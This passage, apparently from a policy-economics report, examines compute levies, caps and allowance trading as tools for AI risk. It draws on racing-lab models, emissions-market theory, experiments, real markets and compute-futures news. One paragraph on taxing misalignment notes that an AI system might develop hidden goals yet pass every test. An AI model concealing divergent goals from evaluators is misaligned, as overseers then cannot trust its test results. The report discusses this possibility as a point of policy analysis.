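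But a levy also takes resources from the firms that pay it, and they might cut safety instead of speed. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, extra resources can also lower the chance of disaster once AGI arrives, but above that number the effect reverses. A compute levy on a small industry could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda says that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources" and suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, but nobody knows whether that is above or below the critical number.

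Economists also disagree about how the number of firms affects risk. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model in which the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but each additional competitor makes the race less reckless.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied the price of compute directly in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. The firms in their model also divide spending between safety and performance, and they calculated numerically how each firm would respond to the others. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which uses a model of this kind, more expensive compute makes AI safer if the cost of safety rises quickly as AI models improve. A levy could help under that condition, but whether real safety research meets it is an empirical question.

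A government could try to avoid the problem by exempting compute used for safety research. Inspectors would then have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which Gan considers harder than distinguishing training from inference.

### How large a charge would stop the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the external cost of racing. Three labs go through the same takeoff period, and each chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total danger over the period by at least

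V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab prefers money sooner. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. If the labs decided together, they would accept the delay whenever it lowered the danger by at least r.

With Gan's numbers, the racing lab's threshold is 8.3% a month and the group's is 0.25%. Most of the difference, 7.5 percentage points, comes from the fear of losing the market. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds.

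| | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common pace | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | | 57% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan doesn't study a tax, but his equations can be used to calculate how large one would have to be to remove a lab's incentive to speed up. At the pace the labs would choose together, arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.75% of a lab's expected payoff, of which 2.5% comes from better odds of winning the market. The lab's own share of the extra danger lowers that payoff by only about 0.08%. The government would therefore have to charge each lab about 2.7% of its expected payoff for every month gained, or $27 billion a month for a lab that expects to be worth $1 trillion.

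The charge depends on the size of the prize, so a fixed price per FLOP would become too low whenever investors grew more optimistic about AI. Even the $27 billion charge corrects only for the effects the labs have on one another. The common pace is the one that is best for the labs and does not account for the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so the right charge is higher.

The 7.5-point figure is also much less certain than it looks, because Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and chose κ to produce that share. If the true share were lower, the same calculation would give a weaker contest and a smaller charge.

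Spending the revenue on safety would help less than one might expect. In Gan's model, when every lab raises its safety research from 5% of compute to 25%, the labs also take more compute from customers and race harder, putting 75% of their compute into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with about 4% if the labs did the same safety research under a common rule on speed.

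### From compute to probability

The social cost of carbon depends on a chain of three estimates, and the middle one is missing for AI.

| Estimate | Carbon | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| From the unit to its first effect | About 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes | About 0.39 points on a scale of capability for each tenfold increase, within one family of models |
| From that effect to harm | Studies of crops, heat deaths and floods | None |
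| From harm to money | Market prices and the value of a life | The value of a life, applied to everyone |

The climate estimates in the middle row are rough, and economists dispute them, but they are based on observed harm. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe or measured how much a one-point gain on a capability scale raises the chance of one.

Gan's model of racing comes closest to filling the gap. When three labs each spend half their compute on capability research, raising that share by one percentage point ends the takeoff period 0.11 months sooner. Each month gained adds 0.083 to the total hazard. If all three labs make the change, the chance of catastrophe rises by about 0.23 percentage points. If a catastrophe costs $100 trillion, as in the earlier run-size example, the expected harm from the extra point of compute is about $230 billion.

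That figure has the form of a social cost of compute, but it depends almost entirely on assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the figure falls to about $140 billion. If safety research produces no knowledge, extra speed lowers the danger at every level of research, because the labs spend less time exposed to dangerous models. The harm is then negative, and the government should subsidise the compute.

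Gan's model also measures compute relative to each lab's starting level rather than in FLOPs, and the danger depends on how fast the lab uses it. If all the labs cut the share of compute devoted to capability research from 50% to 25%, the takeoff period lasts 22 months instead of 18 and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. But their stock of chips keeps growing during that time, so they end up doing only about 15% less research computation. Under a charge per FLOP, they would still pay about 85% of the original bill. A charge that rose steeply with monthly compute use would fit the model better.

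If outside assessors could estimate each lab's hazard, as the AI Futures Project proposes, the government could charge for that hazard rather than for compute. A lab with a 1% monthly chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster would owe $1 trillion a month. Like the levy on record-sized runs, that would amount to a ban. The AI Futures Project itself suggests capping hazard instead.

### Charging for misalignment

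A government could also charge for misalignment, the gap between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue:

tax = revenue × degree of misalignment

A developer with revenue of €10 billion and a misalignment score of 5% would pay €500 million, and nobody would need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to calculate that amount. Bringing the score down to 4% would save the developer €100 million, so it would have a direct reason to spend money on safety.

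Someone would have to produce the score, however. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) describe what it would take to align powerful systems with what they call the will of humanity. They imagine a table with a row for every person alive, recording which possible futures that person would choose after careful thought. Officials would have to collect these preferences, keep them up to date, and combine billions of conflicting ones into a single standard. Konya and colleagues take no position on how best to combine them, and they call their proposals sketches of solutions, or even hypotheses. A tax authority would also need a way to work out which futures a given AI system tends to bring about.

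Developers would then train their systems to get good scores. Growiec and Prettner point to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical measure tends to stop working once people use it for control. They also warn that an AI system may develop different goals from the ones its developer trained it to have. Such a system could score well on every test and still be dangerous, and its developer would pay almost no levy.

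Revenue is also a poor base for the tax. A company that uses a new model only for its own research would owe nothing, as with a token tax, while the developer of a popular chatbot with minor flaws could owe hundreds of millions. Taxing the expected harm from each system instead would fix this, but it would require an estimate of the probability of harm, which a compute levy also needs and which is missing.

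## Theory and laboratory experiments on allowance markets with few traders

A government that cannot work out the right tax rate could cap compute instead and let trading set the price. But a compute market would have perhaps ten large traders, and several of them could deliberately move the price.

### One large firm among many small ones

Hahn (1981), in *An Assessment of the Viability of Marketable Permits*, modelled how one large firm would behave in a market where all the others are small. He was studying a possible market for sulphur emissions in Los Angeles. He revised the model in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1982), published in a journal in 1984. Most later research starts from this model.

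Each small firm takes the price as given. It buys allowances until one more would be worth less to it than the price, so the number it uses doesn't depend on how many the government gave it. The large firm knows that its own trades move the price. When it buys one more allowance, it pushes up the price of all the others it is buying, so it stops early. When it sells one more, it pushes down the price of all the others it is selling, so it holds some back. In symbols, it trades until

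v − P = (Q − A)/S

where v is the value to the large firm of one more allowance, P is the price, Q is the number it uses and A is the number the government gave it. S is how many allowances the small firms give up when the price rises by one euro. The cheapest way to meet the cap is for every firm to value its next allowance equally. The small firms all value theirs at P, so v must equal P too, and that happens only if Q equals A. The outcome is efficient only if the government gives the large firm exactly the number it will use.

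Take an invented market with a cap of 100. The large firm values its next allowance at €100 minus the number it already uses, and so do the small firms taken together. If the large firm uses Q, the small firms use 100 − Q and value their next one at Q, so the price is Q. The large firm gets 100Q − Q²/2 from using allowances and Q(A − Q) from selling the rest, which is a cost if it has to buy. The sum is highest when

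Q = (100 + A)/3

| Allowances given to the large firm | Allowances it uses | Price | Value lost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | €33 | €278 |
| 50 | 50 | €50 | none |
| 100 | 67 | €67 | €278 |

This market is worth at most €7,500 to its firms, so the loss is under 4%. If the government gave the large firm all 100 allowances and banned trade, the loss would be €2,500, so trade with a manipulative seller still recovers almost 90% of what perfect trade would. Hahn's result is a reason to hand out allowances carefully, but on its own it is a weak argument against trading them.

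However, the regulator has to know the number 50. Hahn noted that an authority with full knowledge of every firm's demand could, within limits, steer the large firm to any level of use. But a market is usually attractive because nobody in government needs that knowledge. In AI the right number would also change quickly, because the largest training runs keep growing.

Even a firm that uses half of all allowances has no reason to move the price if it receives exactly half, because it neither buys nor sells.

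### Buying allowances to shut out rivals

The large firm in Hahn's model cares only about its own costs. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) adds that a firm may also buy allowances to keep them from its competitors.

Suppose the large firm in the example gains €30 for each allowance the small firms go without, because it takes some of their customers. If the government gives it A allowances, it now uses (130 + A)/3. With 50 allowances, the number that was efficient before, it buys 10 more and the price rises to €60. The last allowance is worth only €40 to the firm in its own work, but it pays €60 because buying it also harms its rivals.

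| Allowances given to the large firm | Allowances it uses | Loss with trade | Loss if the government bans trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | €44 | €2,500 |
| 20 | 50 | none | €900 |
| 50 | 60 | €100 | none |
| 100 | 77 | €711 | €2,500 |

These losses treat the €30 as money taken from the small firms. The efficient starting point falls to 20 allowances, where a buyer's incentive to keep the price down exactly offsets its incentive to keep allowances from its rivals. For any starting number between about 43 and 65, society is better off if the firms can't trade at all. If the gain were €150 per allowance instead of €30, a firm that started with 50 would buy every allowance in the market.

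In his survey of this research, *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, Montero (2009) doubts that the motive to hurt rivals changes trading much among ordinary polluters. In his example, one large firm and a group of small ones sell the same product and hold equal allowances. The large firm makes less of the product to raise its price, so it needs fewer allowances, and this exactly offsets the extra ones it would have bought to hurt its rivals. The product and allowance prices both end up above the competitive level, yet the firms trade nothing, so an official looking only at the trades would see nothing wrong. Montero says the exact offset depends partly on his choice of numbers.

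There are reasons to expect AI developers to have a stronger motive than power stations to hoard allowances and hold back rivals. A power station that is short of allowances can burn cleaner fuel or fit a filter. Godby (1997), in *The Effect of Market Power in Emission Permit Markets*, points out that hoarding can even backfire, because it may raise the price of the final product so far that rivals find it profitable to produce without allowances. A developer without compute allowances can only train less or find a more efficient method. Montero's offset also seems unlikely to carry over, since a developer in a race gains nothing by training less itself. In Gan's model of racing labs, a lab resists delay mostly for fear of losing the market, so a developer with that fear should be willing to pay a lot to delay a rival.

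Nobody has measured this motive in AI, however, and there is some evidence against it. Google rents computing power to developers whose models compete with its own, which it presumably wouldn't do if denying them that power were worth more than the rent. Godby also notes that exclusion works only if rivals have to operate in the area the cap covers. Developers who can train abroad can't be excluded this way, but the cap doesn't limit them either.

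### Several large firms and no small ones

Hahn's model relies on many small firms to set the price. Economists have extended it to markets where several large firms each decide how much to trade and the small firms take up the difference. They found much the same result, that each large firm must receive exactly as many allowances as it will use.

Montero shows that this version gives unrealistic results when the small firms make up almost none of the market. In his example, one of two identical large firms has all the allowances it could want and the other has none. Any sale then moves the price enormously, so the model predicts that the two large firms will trade almost nothing and that cutting pollution will cost twice as much as it should. Two real firms in that position would negotiate a deal directly.

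In a model by David Malueg and Andrew Yates, every firm is large and tells a central market-maker how much it would buy or sell at each price. Buyers understate what allowances are worth to them and sellers overstate it, so they trade less than they should, though still a good deal. The shortfall shrinks as more firms join. Montero finds this model unsatisfactory too, because it lets each firm shift its schedule up or down but not change its slope. If firms could choose both, he expects that theory would allow many different outcomes, including perfect competition.

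A frontier compute market would look more like this last case than like Hahn's. Theory therefore gives good reasons to expect too little trade among AI developers, but no reliable estimate of the size of the shortfall.

### Large firms that save allowances

Most real markets let firms bank allowances for later use, so a large firm must also decide when to trade. Liski and Montero (2008), in *Market Power in an Exhaustible Resource Market*, studied a market in which the government issues a generous number of allowances at first and fewer later, so that firms save some of the early ones. They found that a large seller can still push up the price but a large buyer can't push it down. The version published in 2011 is more cautious about buyers, concluding that their power is much smaller but doesn't vanish.

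To keep the price low, a large buyer would have to buy few allowances both now and later. But once it had used up its saved allowances, it would want more and would pay for them. Small firms expect this, so they hold on to their allowances instead of selling cheaply, and the price hardly falls. The large seller doesn't have this problem because it can release its stock slowly.

Montero gives an example in which one large firm and a group of small ones have the same costs. Both sides would emit 2 units a year without controls and receive allowances for 1. There are also 5 extra allowances at the start, and the interest rate is 10%.

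| Who receives the 5 extra allowances | Starting price | Years until they run out | Loss compared with competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared equally, with perfect competition | 0.449 | 8.0 | none |
| Small firms receive them all | 0.429 | 8.5 | 7% |
| Large firm receives them all | 0.70 | 9.5 | 28% |

The large buyer and the large seller did equal damage in the invented market with a cap of 100, where firms could not bank allowances. When firms can bank them, the seller does four times as much. Liski and Montero take this as an argument for auctioning allowances rather than giving them away, because an auction makes every large firm a buyer.

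That is good advice for Hahn's problem, but it may make exclusion worse. In the example with the €30 gain, the large firm held back because buying more would raise the price it paid. If banking removes its influence over the price, it has no reason to hold back and would end up with 65 allowances whatever it started with. Liski and Montero's result also depends on small firms that can wait, and frontier AI has none.

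### Market power in the laboratory

Economists can test some of this in laboratory markets. The experimenter gives each participant a sheet showing what each coupon is worth to them, lets them trade, and pays them cash according to their profits.

In each of Godby's markets, one dominant firm traded with ten small ones in a double auction, where anyone can post an offer to buy or sell at any moment and anyone else can accept it. Godby chose the starting allocation to give the dominant firm as much power as possible, either as seller or as buyer. *Strategic Manipulation of Pollution Permit Markets* describes four versions of the experiment. In two, no firm could influence the price of the final product, so the dominant firm could gain only by moving the allowance price. In the other two, the firms also competed to sell the product, so the dominant firm could gain by shutting the others out.

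The dominant firm repeatedly manipulated the market. It used allowances wastefully, raised its own profits and squeezed rivals out of the product market. Godby concluded that allowance trading can make an industry less efficient when one firm has this much power, like the large firm that started with 50 in the example above. A later article, *Market Power in Laboratory Emission Permit Markets* (2002), reports that the manipulation took the form the theory predicts.

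This was surprising because many economists thought a double auction kept monopolists in check. About half of eight earlier single-seller sessions, run by Vernon Smith alone and then with Arlington Williams, settled near the competitive price. Buyers refused to pay more and waited for the seller to give in, though the waiting reduced the number of trades. Muller, Mestelman and colleagues (2002), in *Can Double Auctions Control Monopoly and Monopsony Power in Emissions Trading Markets?*, ran 24 markets to test whether double auctions do limit such power. They changed the market's structure and then changed it back with the same people, so that differences between groups could not explain the results. They found clear evidence that dominant traders exploited their position.

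### Testing the rules

Other experiments compare rules that a regulator could choose, such as whether traders may bank allowances. In an experiment by Timothy Cason and Lata Gangadharan, each trader picked a level of emissions, and chance then raised or lowered it. In some sessions, chance moved everyone's emissions in the same direction, as a mild or hard winter does for power companies. Without banking, the price fell by as much as 90% or rose by up to 50% once traders learned how their emissions had changed. The price was much steadier with banking (Cason 2010, *What Can Laboratory Experiments Teach Us About Emissions Permit Market Design?*).

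Banking also made participants under-report their emissions more. They reported their own emissions and faced random inspections and fines. Without banking, an unused allowance was worthless at the end of the period, but with banking it could be sold later, so under-reporting was more profitable. The false reports added to the supply of allowances, and the price fell further and further below the €88 to €91 range (in laboratory money) that honest reporting would have produced. A compute regulator that couldn't check developers' reports would have the same problem, and each false report would matter more if there were fewer firms.

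*Price and Quantity “Collars” for Stabilizing Emissions Allowance Prices* (Holt and Shobe, 2015) compared two ways of steadying prices after random shocks. A price collar sets a minimum auction price and a soft upper limit, while a quantity collar changes the number of allowances on sale, as the EU does with its reserve. The price collar left traders better off overall and, according to the version published in 2016, also made prices less variable. The quantity collar brought no comparable gain, probably because traders need some saved allowances to absorb shocks, and a rule based on the number saved treats a healthy buffer the same way as a glut of the same size.

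A price collar would also restrain a dominant firm. Suppose the regulator in the invented market sells extra allowances at €55 to anyone who asks and buys them back at €45. The firm that held all 100 allowances now uses 55 instead of 67, since it can't push the price above €55, and the loss falls from €278 to €25. The firm that wanted to deprive its rivals of allowances also stops at 55 allowances, because its rivals can buy from the regulator. The regulator doesn't have to sell any allowances in either case.

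But the promise has to be believable, and for AI this means a government that thinks more compute is dangerous must be ready to sell allowances for more of it. That is acceptable if the danger rises gradually with total compute. If the danger jumps past some level, a price floor without a ceiling would be better.

A regulator could instead limit how many allowances one firm may hold, as California does. *Emission Market Design*, which tests California's rules in a laboratory, finds that tight holding limits sharply reduced banking, reduced trading, made prices swing more and made the market less efficient. With ten developers, the limit would constrain firms even more. A limit low enough to stop hoarding might also stop a developer from saving for one large run. The system would then hardly be a market, but a safety regulator may want exactly that restriction.

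### Cooperating to avoid a threshold

Developers could also agree among themselves to hold back. Experiments on climate cooperation bear on this, because some of them include a threshold harm.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) put 180 students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If a group collected €120, its members kept what they had left. If it fell short, they all lost their savings with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

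| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Groups that reached €120 | Expected savings of a student if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | none of 10 | €36 |

A student finished with €20 if everyone in the group paid a fair share. When disaster was 90% likely, paying was therefore worth five times as much as not paying, but half the groups still failed.

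These students knew how much their group had to contribute. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know. Their groups of ten could discuss targets before contributing. When the threshold was exactly 150 units, most groups reached it. When it could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed and disaster became almost certain. When the threshold was known, uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did little to reduce cooperation.

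In a hypothetical example, ten people each lose €15 unless the group pays €100 in total. If nine have paid €10 each, the tenth does better to pay €10 than to lose €15. If the required total is instead equally likely to be anything from €50 to €150, each extra euro within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the person who pays it, so nobody gains by paying, even though the group would.

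AI developers face the version with an uncertain threshold. In the earlier example with training runs, a run 10% larger than any before carried a 1.4% chance of disaster. A developer worth $1 trillion that would lose everything in the disaster should count that risk as a cost of about $14 billion, and it will go ahead if the lead is worth more. A voluntary promise to stay at the largest safe size is therefore fragile, even though everyone knows what that size is. The experiments support an enforced limit. Talks may still help, since Barrett and Dannenberg's groups did well when the threshold was sharp, and better science about where danger begins would make an agreement easier to keep.

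### What student subjects can show

Most participants in allowance experiments are students, who play for small sums over an hour or two. The experiments are useful for testing whether a rule works as its designer expected. In 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency began running auctions for sulphur allowances in which the sellers who asked the least received the highest bids. In laboratory versions of the auction, sellers soon learned to ask for less than their allowances were worth, which pulled the price down. The agency kept the rule anyway, and between 2003 and 2009 hardly anyone else sold allowances there. In California, officials were persuaded to stagger the expiry dates of allowances by a handful of laboratory sessions in which a single date had made prices spike and crash.

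The small number of participants is less of a drawback here than in most such research. Eleven students are a poor model of the EU carbon market, which covers 10,000 installations, but a frontier compute market would also have about eleven traders.

Experiments with students can't show what an allowance is worth, because the experimenter sets its value. Godby's dominant firms shut out their rivals in a market he had designed to make that profitable. Finding out whether it would be profitable for an AI developer, or whether compute is a good measure of danger, requires evidence from the AI industry. Students also can't sue the regulator, lobby for a larger cap, merge with a competitor or wait three years, as companies can.

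The wording of the instructions also matters more than experimenters used to assume. Most of these studies never mention pollution and have people trade "coupons". Leigh Raymond and Cason told some participants to imagine running a power station that burned fossil fuel, expecting this to make them more honest, but those participants reported their emissions truthfully less often. The effect was as large as that of doubling the chance of an inspection from 25% to 50%.

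## How real allowance markets with few participants have worked

Several real allowance markets have had few participants, or a few large ones among many small ones.

### The Fox River

Wisconsin set up one of the smallest of these markets in 1981. It let paper mills and town sewage works along the Fox River trade rights to discharge waste that uses up the oxygen in the water. About twenty dischargers took part, but they were spread over separate stretches of the river, so each had only a handful of possible trading partners. Early studies predicted savings of around $7 million a year. Only one trade took place in the first six years, when a mill closed its treatment plant and sent its waste to a town's sewage works, so no market price formed.

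According to EconPort's teaching case *The Fox River Fiasco*, the market was too small and interconnected, and its rules were too complicated. A mill couldn't trade solely to save money, the usual reason to trade. The rights also lasted only five years, so a mill that bought them instead of building a treatment plant might have had to build the plant anyway.

Rules like these could have made a market of any size fail, so the Fox River is weak evidence that twenty traders are too few. It shows more about what happens when officials allow trading but distrust it. A safety regulator that had to approve every transfer of compute allowances could easily end up in the same position.

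### Los Angeles smog credits

Southern California's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, or RECLAIM, was much larger, with 390 participants at the start and 364 later (Kolstad and Wolak, 2003, *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices*). From 1994 it covered most firms around Los Angeles that emitted more than four tons a year of nitrogen oxides or sulphur oxides. It gave them tradable credits, each allowing one pound of emissions in a stated year.

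Until 1999, officials issued more credits than firms needed. The supply then fell below emissions just as California's new wholesale electricity market ran short of power. The average price of a nitrogen oxide credit for the year 2000 rose from $2.25 in 1999 to $21.11 in 2000.

Scarcity alone would have raised the price of credits, but Kolstad and Wolak argue that some power companies wanted credits to be expensive. The highest accepted bid set the electricity price for every seller. A company that bid far above its costs risked trouble with regulators, and expensive credits made its costs look higher, so it could bid more with less risk.

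Suppose a company sells 5,000 megawatt-hours of electricity an hour, and its Los Angeles plant emits one pound of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. It buys 1,000 credits at $21 each when it could have paid $2, spending an extra $19,000. If it then raises its bid by $19 and that bid sets the market price, it earns an extra $95,000 an hour. A company that also has plants outside the district gains most, because it gets the higher price for their electricity without needing credits.

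Companies with plants both inside and outside the district paid significantly more than other buyers for 2000 and 2001 credits, but the same as them for 1998 and 1999 credits. The gap remained after Kolstad and Wolak controlled for the date of each purchase. The average size of a trade in 2000 and 2001 credits fell from 134,000 credits in 1998 to 11,900 in 2001, as one would expect if some buyers were trading mainly to have a price to cite.

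The companies' behaviour in the electricity market also fits this pattern. They ran their Los Angeles plants harder in 2000 than we would expect if credits were a real cost. Kolstad and Wolak also calculated the costs implied by the companies' bids. An extra dollar of fuel cost raised the implied cost by about a dollar, but an extra dollar of credit cost raised it by significantly less.

None of this proves intent, because a company that runs short of credits and needs them quickly may also buy small lots at bad prices. Other economists have treated the credits as a real cost of generation. Kolstad and Wolak have stronger support for their claims that the market was extremely thin, despite its 364 participants, and that anyone who had tried to sell a large part of their credits in 2000 would have brought the price back down. By the middle of 2001, regulators had in effect suspended power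 plants from the market.

In Hahn's model, a large buyer keeps the allowance price down, but in Los Angeles large buyers seem to have gained from pushing it up because they made their money selling electricity. AI developers have no electricity regulator to persuade, but they too would judge allowance prices by how they affected their position in the AI market.

### Power companies in Europe

The economist Beat Hintermann found a similar incentive in the first period of the EU carbon market, from 2005 to 2007. Trading grew from about 320 million allowances in 2005 to about 2.1 billion in 2007, but a few power companies owned many of the largest installations.

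Suppose a power company emits 100 million tonnes a year, holds 80 million free allowances and sells 200 million megawatt-hours. If the allowance price rises by €1, the 20 million allowances it has to buy cost €20 million more. Power companies pass most or all of the carbon price on to their customers, so the electricity price might rise by €0.50 per megawatt-hour, which would earn the company an extra €100 million. The company would then gain €80 million overall from the higher allowance price, even though it has to buy allowances.

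Hintermann calculated that the largest power companies in Germany, Britain and the Nordic countries had received enough free allowances to be in this position. He assumed that they could move the price and didn't show that they had done so. The allowance price reached about €30 in April 2006, halved within days when the first emissions reports revealed a surplus, and was close to zero by the end of 2007. Much of this rise and fall can be explained without manipulation, because traders didn't know about the surplus until the reports came out.

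### South Korea and the American sulphur market

South Korea's carbon market opened in 2015 with 525 companies and more than 500 million tonnes of emissions a year, yet companies traded only around 1% of the first year's allowances, and on many days they traded none. Companies with spare allowances mostly kept them because they expected a shortage later and feared that officials would give them fewer next time if they sold. At first, hardly anyone except the covered companies could trade. The state utility KEPCO owns the main power generators, so many of the biggest buyers also had the same parent. The price rose from about 8,000 won in 2015 to around 40,000 won (roughly €30) in early 2020, then fell below 10,000 won by 2023.

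The American market for sulphur dioxide allowances worked much better. It began in 1995 with 263 of the dirtiest generating units and expanded to more than 2,000 units in 2000. That year, unrelated companies traded over 12 million allowances, more than the government issued for the year. Every allowance was identical, companies didn't need permission to trade, and brokers published prices. For most of the first decade, an allowance cost between $100 and $200. The price passed $1,500 in late 2005, when the government planned much tighter limits, and fell almost to zero a few years later, after a court ruling and new rules overturned those plans. Having many traders kept any one of them from setting the price, but it didn't protect the market from changes in policy.

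South Korea's market had more than enough companies for competition but almost no trade, so having many participants isn't enough to produce active trading. It does help, though, and a compute market would have far fewer participants than any of these markets except the Fox River's.

### How many developers would trade

Epoch AI lists 33 models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold in EU law. They come from 12 developers: seven American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. Only two appear to exceed 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York. One is xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, and the other is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though that estimate is speculative.

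The newest models on that list date from mid-2025, and the largest runs have kept growing, so more developers have probably passed 10^26 since then. Others have stopped competing, such as Inflection, whose founders left for Microsoft in 2024. Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It couldn't rule out that another 22 models belong on the list.

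Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a more recent estimate of the developers' shares of compute. It covers all the compute that the five largest American developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
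| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 10% |

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. American authorities call a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated. The five developers score about 2,220, which is between the scores of four and five equal firms. The estimates are rough, especially for Google DeepMind. If its true figure is at the top of Epoch AI's range, the index is about 2,450.

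The index also depends on who needs allowances. The second row below adds five hypothetical developers with 300,000 chips each, because the Epoch AI estimates don't yet cover Chinese developers.

| Who must hold allowances | Concentration index |
|---|---|
| The five American developers | 2,220 |
| Those five and five smaller developers | 1,510 |
| Every user of AI compute | 330 |
| Every owner of AI chips | 1,100 or more |

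In the third row, the rest of the world's AI compute is assumed to belong to users too small to affect the index. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at about 16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so the five developers used a little under 40% of it. The last row is based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which puts Google's share of the world's AI compute at about 25% and the combined share of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at over 70%.

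A cap on all AI compute could therefore have a reasonably competitive market if thousands of ordinary users held allowances themselves. But that cap would fall mostly on businesses that run finished models. The firms in the first two rows carry out the dangerous runs, and a market for those runs would have few participants and little trading.

The index also doesn't measure the gap between each firm's allocation and its use, which is what matters in Hahn's model. In AI that gap opens quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If compute grew in line with spending, Anthropic's share of the two firms' combined compute would rise from 41% to 48% in a year. Allocating allowances by the old shares would make Anthropic a large buyer and OpenAI its most obvious seller.

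### Suppliers that are also rivals and shareholders

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own large models. Meta also rents from Google, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents out some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Several of these suppliers own shares in their customers. In early 2025, Google held about 14% of Anthropic, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in it. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring that October. These stakes have probably changed since, because both developers have raised more money.

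It therefore matters whether the cloud company or the developer must hold the allowances. Cloud companies would be easier for a regulator to check because they have the records. But if they held the allowances, Google would decide how to divide its allowances between Anthropic's training and its own, and it would know its rival's plans well in advance. If developers held them, Google could still delay a rival by refusing it chips, as any supplier can today.

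Shareholdings, by contrast, make exclusion a little less attractive, because a company that owns 14% of a rival loses 14 cents for every euro that its hoarding costs the rival. They also make prices less informative, because a sale between Google and Anthropic might reflect their wider relationship more than the value of an allowance. If Google could direct all of Anthropic's trading, the index for the five developers would rise from 2,220 to about 3,220. A minority shareholder can't do that, so 3,220 is an upper limit.

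### Futures in rented compute

A futures contract sets a price today for a trade at a later date. In August 2026, CME Group (2026), which runs the world's largest futures exchanges, announced two futures contracts on the rental price of AI chips, one for Nvidia's H100 and one for its newer B200. Trading was to start on 5 October. Each contract covers 730 chip-hours, or one month of one chip, and traders could buy up to 36 months ahead. The contracts would be settled in cash rather than by delivering compute, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*.

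The case for compute markets is that renting compute is clumsy. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a developer who has to phone a cloud company for a price and has no easy way to compare offers. Salmon also describes a planned exchange where a developer could bid for B200 chips but accept more hours on H100s at a lower price. The people he quotes in favour of the idea are building that exchange.

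The American futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), has doubts about compute derivatives. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) notes that companies mostly agree compute rents in private, that prices vary greatly by provider, region and contract, and that dominant firms may be able to manipulate them. CME's chief executive questioned the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offers a similar product, according to Bautzer's *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026). The contracts missed their October launch date. In November the CFTC extended its review by at least 60 days, which puts the first trades in early 2027 at the earliest, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, citing the Financial Times.

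Even a successful futures market would price chip rentals rather than allowances. Suppose that a chip-hour costs $2 to supply and that, under a cap, the last buyer would pay $3 for it, so the allowance is worth $1. If cloud companies must hold the allowances, they add the dollar to the rent, and futures prices rise as soon as traders expect the cap. If developers must hold them, the rent stays at $2 and the futures price doesn't reflect the allowance's value. Rents also move with chip shortages and electricity prices, so traders would struggle to isolate the cap's effect.

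At the €1 million per 10^24 FLOP used in earlier examples, an allowance for one hour of an H100 at full speed would cost €3.60. H100s have typically rented for a few dollars an hour, so the charge would roughly double the cost of compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use the amount of compute covered by 38,000 of CME's H100 contracts. A developer that bought that many to protect itself against rising rents would gain about $277,000 each time the index rose by one cent. If the index relied on few reported deals, the developer could afford to overpay for some small rentals to push the index up, much as Kolstad and Wolak suspect power companies did with credits.

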